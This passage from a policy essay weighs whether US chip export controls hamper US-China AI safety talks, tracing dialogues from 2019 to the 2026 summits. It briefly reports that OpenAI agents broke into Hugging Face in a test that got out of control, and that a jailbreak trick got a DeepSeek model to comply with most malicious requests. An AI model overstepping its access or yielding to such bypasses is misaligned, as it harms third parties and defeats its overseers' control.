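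In July, after the summit, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) proposed an even stricter separation in a Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They would keep export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. Technical officials would regularly exchange information about risks and how to reduce them, but neither government would make its own safety measures depend on the other's. Their model is the 2024 statement in which the two presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government already thought this was sensible, so neither had to give anything up. The separation would also bind Washington, which could not use the talks to limit China's AI.

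MacCarthy and Schonander reject Fu's claim that the controls spoil cooperation, at least for exchanges of this kind. But they also write that red lines and limits on releasing models would have to wait until confidence-building "restores a minimum level of trust". This concedes an important point to Fu, because if distrust rules out firmer agreements and the controls add to distrust, then the controls hinder work on safety even while the experts keep meeting. A modest exchange can survive the controls because it requires so little trust, but it would not restrain anyone. In practice, though, the two sides are close, since Fu's colleagues at CISS have proposed much the same kind of exchange.

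### The case that controls make AI safer

Some supporters of export controls reverse Fu's argument, claiming that restricting China's access to chips makes AI safer. Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, made the fullest case for this in *2028* (May 2026). It argues that if Chinese developers are level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic believes that tighter controls and action against Chinese firms that copy American models by training on their answers could secure a US lead of 12 to 24 months. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but thinks their prospects "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage".

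Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers are less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese AI labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. When US government testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, one of DeepSeek's models complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested for comparison.

Fu and Anthropic agree that rivalry makes AI more dangerous, but Fu wants to improve relations between the rivals while Anthropic wants to widen the gap between them. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and could profit from the policy it recommends, though that does not make its argument wrong. A more serious problem with the argument is that American companies also race each other, and chip controls on China do not change that. A lead over China gives the United States time for safety work, but the leading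 companies have to choose to use it that way.

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at President Biden's National Security Council, argues that tighter technology controls would make China more willing to accept limits on AI. He wrote in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, shortly before the summit, that China will not accept serious limits on its AI while it believes it can catch up. He put the American lead at eight months and thought that much tighter controls could widen it to 18 or 24. In his account, Chinese leaders would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would keep to an agreement because they feared detection and reprisal. In the meantime, he would hold narrow safety talks that exclude export controls, and apply "maximum pressure". The alternatives, in his view, are to ease the controls and trust in China's good faith, or to wait for a disaster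 that changes Beijing's mind.

McGuire accepts that the worst risks will eventually require cooperation with China but denies that US restrictions are preventing it. He told Mallaby that the Biden administration considered managing AI jointly with China but judged this far riskier than keeping a large American lead, and did not expect China to cooperate in good faith. His best evidence against Fu is that the United States quietly cooperated with Moscow during the Cold War on devices that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code, although the two countries were opposed on almost everything else.

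The history of nuclear agreements only partly supports McGuire's theory of leverage. He points out that the first agreements came in 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States then had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, which fits his theory. But the two countries did not cap their long-range missiles until 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. McGuire also reports that Chinese strategists see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages. An American offer made with a two-year lead in AI would look very much like an attempt to do that, and the United States would have less reason to accept limits on itself.

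Other critics worry about how the case for tighter controls sounds in Beijing. Domino Theory, a news site, quotes Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA Group, who objects to Anthropic publicly attributing Chinese progress to loopholes and illicit copying. He thinks this "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". In the CISS commentary *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong adds that when the same words describe a real risk and justify shutting out a competitor, "it's difficult to tell one purpose from the other". Dong's point is a more precise version of Fu's complaint about a poisoned atmosphere. If Washington presents its controls as a safety measure, Chinese officials may start to suspect any American proposal about safety.

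The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, sided with McGuire on leverage. He told CNBC during the summit that the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead as the United States was. Bessent and Triolo could both be right, because a lead may bring China into talks while the methods used to keep that lead reduce what China will agree to.

### Whether China has a matching partner

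Fu blames the United States for the lack of cooperation, but American officials might reasonably ask which Chinese body they would work with. CnAISDA is the obvious candidate, but Singer and colleagues found in June 2025 that its main function was to represent China abroad. Its website appeared to exist only in English. They also found that it did not appear built to test the most advanced models itself, as the British and American institutes do. They could find no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, whereas Britain's institute had more than 100 full-time staff and £50 million a year. *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, also questioned CnAISDA's testing capability and its role within China.

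When someone in Paris asked why China had no single institute, Fu replied that many Chinese ministries, research institutions and companies already worked on AI safety, and that a network would let them all take part and share what they knew. This is a fair defence, since Canada, France and India have also built their institutes out of existing organisations and several of CnAISDA's members do test models, though Singer and colleagues say the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. They also give a more political reason for the network, that it spared the government from choosing among the groups that wanted to become China's institute. But Fu does not say who could commit the members to a joint test with foreign partners or decide which results to share with them.

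This objection weakens Fu's claim that US restrictions are the obstacle, since relaxing them would not give CnAISDA a laboratory or a staff. It does not contradict her view that the two countries need each other. The United States is an uncertain partner too. At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance said the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", and the United States declined to sign the final statement, which China signed.

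## US–China talks on AI since 2019 and the effect of the controls

Fu argues that US controls spoil the conditions for cooperation, which implies that talks on AI should have become rarer or less useful as Washington tightened the controls. The evidence is mixed. Chinese and American experts have kept meeting since 2019, and the two governments discussed AI in 2024 and again in 2026 while strict chip controls were in force. But the governments have agreed on nothing that would limit the AI systems either country can build, and the controls seem to have hindered the first official talks.

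### Fourteen rounds of unofficial talks

The longest-running channel is the track-two dialogue between CISS and the Brookings Institution, in which experts and former officials take part without representing their governments. Fu and Allen, who helped lead it, describe the first three rounds, held in Beijing in October 2019, in Munich in February 2020 and online in October 2020. These rounds dealt with military AI: which targets should be off limits, how to keep people in charge of AI-enabled weapons, what data the weapons may learn from, and how the two countries could promote international rules.

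The participants agreed that such weapons should comply with the laws of war, that humans should oversee or control them, and that the talks should continue. They also worried that machine-learning systems fail unexpectedly, and wanted more testing. The Chinese side proposed grading weapons on five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated, to clarify the role people must play at each. Allen cautioned that these were the experts' views and not necessarily those of their governments.

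By June 2026, after nearly seven years, the dialogue had completed 14 rounds and the two sides had published three reports on AI terminology, according to Xiao and colleagues. Shared terminology matters because a promise to keep weapons under "human control" would achieve little if two armies meant different things by the phrase.

The controls have never stopped this unofficial dialogue, but that is weak evidence against Fu's argument, because the participants give up nothing by talking and cannot make binding commitments. Official talks are a better test of her argument.

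### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, a month after Washington had tightened its chip rules. The talks took place in Geneva the following May. Singer writes that the American side brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts "who were motivated to lift export controls". He thinks the meeting produced no meaningful progress. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, takes a more favorable view in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, where he writes that Geneva made AI a standing item in dialogue between the governments. However, more than two years passed before they held another round of talks dedicated to AI.

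Singer's account is probably the best evidence for Fu's argument. In it, the Chinese delegation wanted to talk about the controls, which displaced a discussion of safety. But this was also Beijing's choice. It could have sent scientists to Geneva and complained about chips elsewhere, as governments often do when they want to protect one negotiation from a dispute in another. Singer does not say how he knows what the Chinese delegates wanted, and he opposes trading chips for safety, so his account deserves some caution.

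In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had not relaxed its chip controls in exchange, and it tightened them again just over two weeks later. Four months before the agreement, China had suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, but that dispute did not prevent the presidents from agreeing on this principle. The principle required little of either country and came with no means of checking compliance.

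### The summits of 2026

Official contact on AI then lapsed. Trump and Xi mentioned AI when they met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, and both governments said afterwards that they would pursue cooperation on it. At their Beijing summit in May 2026 they agreed to start a government dialogue. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports an argument by some former US officials that safety talks would serve US interests by giving Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That prospect also gives China a reason to say very little in the talks.

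The first session took place in September, a few days before Xi's state visit to the United States. It was part of the eighth round of trade consultations between the two countries, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng on 20 September. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency hotline for AI safety incidents, as the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報 reported in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* ("Bessent says China and the US will hold more AI safety talks in Shenzhen in two months"). Bessent wanted the governments to reach a common understanding of the main risks, including runaway AI agents and attacks by non-state groups.

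The presidents endorsed both ideas during the visit. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which nearly match. The White House announcement uses the term "super intelligence" and gives the date of the next exchange as by November, while the Chinese one uses "AI" and gives the date as in November.

The incident channel is the most practical result so far. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that got out of control. Had the platform been Chinese, Beijing might have mistaken the accident for an American attack. A call from Washington could help in such a case, but only if Beijing believed it. Fu's concern about trust is well founded here, because a hotline can't make a message credible. Much about the channel is also undecided or unpublished. According to EconoTimes'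 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements don't cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the next stage to involve the two sides sharing good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that when the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His wording shifted during the interview from "any military decisions" to a "major military operation", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The difference matters because most uses of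 AI in war, such as choosing one target among hundreds, fall well short of launching a major operation. Still, the understanding covers more than the nuclear statement did, and it resembles what the track-two participants had agreed six years earlier.

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November as planned. The accounts of Shenzhen describe an agreement between the presidents but no working session of officials. On 24 November, the Chinese business site Caixin ran a commentary by Gilad Abiri on what the dialogue should discuss next, and its photo caption still described the next round as due that month. In October, when a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend, its spokesperson told the reporter to ask "the competent department", according to the news site Wallstreetcn.

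### Talks and controls side by side

| Step | Main US controls in force | Last major change before it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019: first track-two round | Huawei on the Entity List | Tightened, May 2019 |
| November 2023: presidents agree to hold AI talks | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking tools | Tightened, October 2023 |
| May 2024: Geneva meeting | The same | Tightened, October 2023 |
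| November 2024: nuclear statement | The same | Tightened, October 2023 |
| May 2026: Beijing summit | The same, but H200 licences possible | Eased, January 2026 |
| September 2026: first renewed dialogue, incident channel | The same | Eased, January 2026 |
| November 2026: Shenzhen understanding on military AI | The same, plus limits on remote access | Tightened that week |

This comparison contradicts the strong claim that the controls prevent cooperation. Official talks began soon after one tightening of the controls. Washington issued another, the November rule on remote access, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen and reached a further agreement.

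The United States eased some controls before the talks resumed, which fits Fu's account, but access to chips was probably not what brought China back. Washington allowed sales of the H20 again in July 2025, suspended the expansion of the Entity List that November and opened the way for the H200 in January 2026. Four months later, the two presidents agreed to talk about AI. But the Entity List suspension was part of a trade truce. In return, the United States got a delay in China's new controls on rare earths, the metals that many high-technology products need, rather than safety talks. China has also ordered few H200s. Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders", which he put down to China's wish to build its own chip industry, AsiaOne reports. China may still have valued the easing as a gesture.

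Chinese officials also avoided making the talks conditional on American restraint. On 16 November, a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether a new US agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains would affect the coming summit. The spokesperson criticised "closed and exclusive small circles" in AI, then said only that the two sides were in contact about the meeting, according to China News Service. The summit went ahead after this complaint, which is very close to Fu's.

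### Why the talks resumed

The advanced-chip controls were in place before, during and after the two-year gap in talks, so their existence alone cannot explain why the talks stopped and then resumed.

The most convincing explanation is alarm at what AI models can now do. Singer argued for talks in May 2026, pointing out that leading models had found security flaws that human experts had missed for decades, and that Bessent was warning of large-scale AI attacks on American banks. Singer expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon. The Hugging Face break-in followed in July, and two months later Bessent told an interviewer that he wanted to discuss runaway agents with China. The risks officials now discuss are recent and specific, which was much less true in Geneva. This explanation also fits Fu's account of the Cold War, in which fear made rivals cooperate.

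Leaders' politics mattered too. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December, with a fourth meeting planned in Miami, and they needed results to announce at each one. Sun, of CISS, thinks Trump's wish to be seen as a "peace president" leaves room for a wider agreement on AI and nuclear weapons. The AI dialogue began within the trade consultations, under the officials responsible for tariffs, so it benefited from the general truce. But handling safety alongside tariffs and chips makes it easy for either side to use one as leverage over another, and it is nearly the opposite of the separation that MacCarthy and Schonander recommended in July.

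The choice of delegates may also explain part of what went wrong in 2024. American engineers and Chinese diplomats would have struggled to discuss how to test a model even if the US had not restricted chip sales to China. In 2026, finance and trade officials led for both countries. The two sides were better matched, but an exchange on testing methods will require people who have tested models.

### Whether the controls make the agreements shallower

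The weaker version of Fu's claim is that controls leave room for talks but keep them shallow. The results of 2026 are modest: an exchange of views, a channel for alerts and a principle about human involvement in war. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement in Shenzhen on "minimum guardrails", but that phrase could describe the measures already listed. The two countries have no agreed limit on training or releasing a dangerous model, and no inspections.

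The controls could well be one reason. Inspecting an AI developer means learning about its computing power, and a Chinese company would be reluctant to reveal where it gets its chips to a government that is trying to cut off the supply. Beijing would also find it hard to agree to slow down while it believes that the United States wants to keep it behind. Both explanations are plausible, and the Geneva talks give some support to the idea that discussion of chips crowds out discussion of safety. But nobody has shown what the two countries would have agreed to without the controls.

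American reluctance explains the thin agreements just as well as the controls do. According to ChinaTechNews, Trump said in September that he did not want to add guardrails because he wished to preserve US leadership. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. The wish to stay ahead thus leads to both the controls and the thin agreements. If Washington dropped the controls but still wanted to stay ahead, it would probably keep refusing binding limits.

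Fu could accept this, since she complains about American efforts to hold China back in general, not just export rules. But a claim this broad is less useful to policymakers. It is close to saying that rivals find it hard to trust each other, and it gives no reason to think that changing any particular rule would help.

### Joint research

Fu's other concern is that restrictions separate scientists. The Stanford data she cites do show a slowdown in collaboration. The *AI Index Report 2023* found that the number of AI papers with authors in both countries had roughly quadrupled since 2010, but grew by only 2.1 per cent between 2020 and 2021, the slowest rate in that period. The slowdown came before the chip controls of October 2022 and fits better with the pandemic, the visa limits that the first Trump administration placed on some Chinese graduate students, and the Justice Department's investigations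 of academics with links to China.

Collaboration appears to have shrunk to a small share of leading research without disappearing. The magazine Wired found that about 3 per cent of the papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, had authors at both American and Chinese institutions, much the same as the year before. These counts cover all AI research, so they can't show whether safety work has suffered more or less than the rest. They also miss projects that researchers never proposed because they expected trouble with visas or funding.

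### China's own export controls

On 16 October 2026, three weeks after the two governments agreed on their dialogue, Beijing published its own draft list of export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's October report, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, describes the main terms. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use such models through websites and apps. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source releases would need only simpler licensing. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

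The draft is narrower than the American rules in important ways. It covers what Chinese developers produce, whereas the United States restricts the equipment others need to develop AI at all, and the commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export. Fu might reasonably see the draft as a reaction to years of American pressure, but it is still hard to reconcile with an account in which only one country creates the barriers. The ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse. If that is a legitimate reason for China to control AI exports, it is also one for the United States, and the question becomes which restrictions go too far rather than whether countries may restrict technology. Fu's general complaint about "geopolitical interference" doesn't help much in answering that question.

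### How Fu's colleagues put the case in 2026

The scholars at Fu's centre have moved some way towards this more practical argument. Xiao Qian, its deputy director, opens the June collection with an essay she wrote shortly before the Beijing summit. She is more explicit than Fu about which policies she means, naming export controls, investment restrictions and technology alliances, and she too thinks that Washington's rivalry with China leaves less room for cooperation. But she starts from the fact that experts on both sides "are still talking to each other seriously about AI risks", and treats safety as one of the few subjects on which the governments can still work together. Her essay treats American pressure as something closer to a condition that both countries have to work around, whereas Fu's best-known texts present it as what has gone wrong.

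Sun hardly mentions the controls when he lists the obstacles. He blames the secrecy around nuclear weapons, the difficulty of verifying promises and a persistent lack of strategic trust. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so he proposes that experts go through the decisions in such a system step by step and look for red lines that both militaries could accept. He also suggests asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt the 2024 nuclear principle, and extending it to other powerful weapons. Five months later in Shenzhen, after the chip controls had tightened further, the presidents took a step toward that extension.
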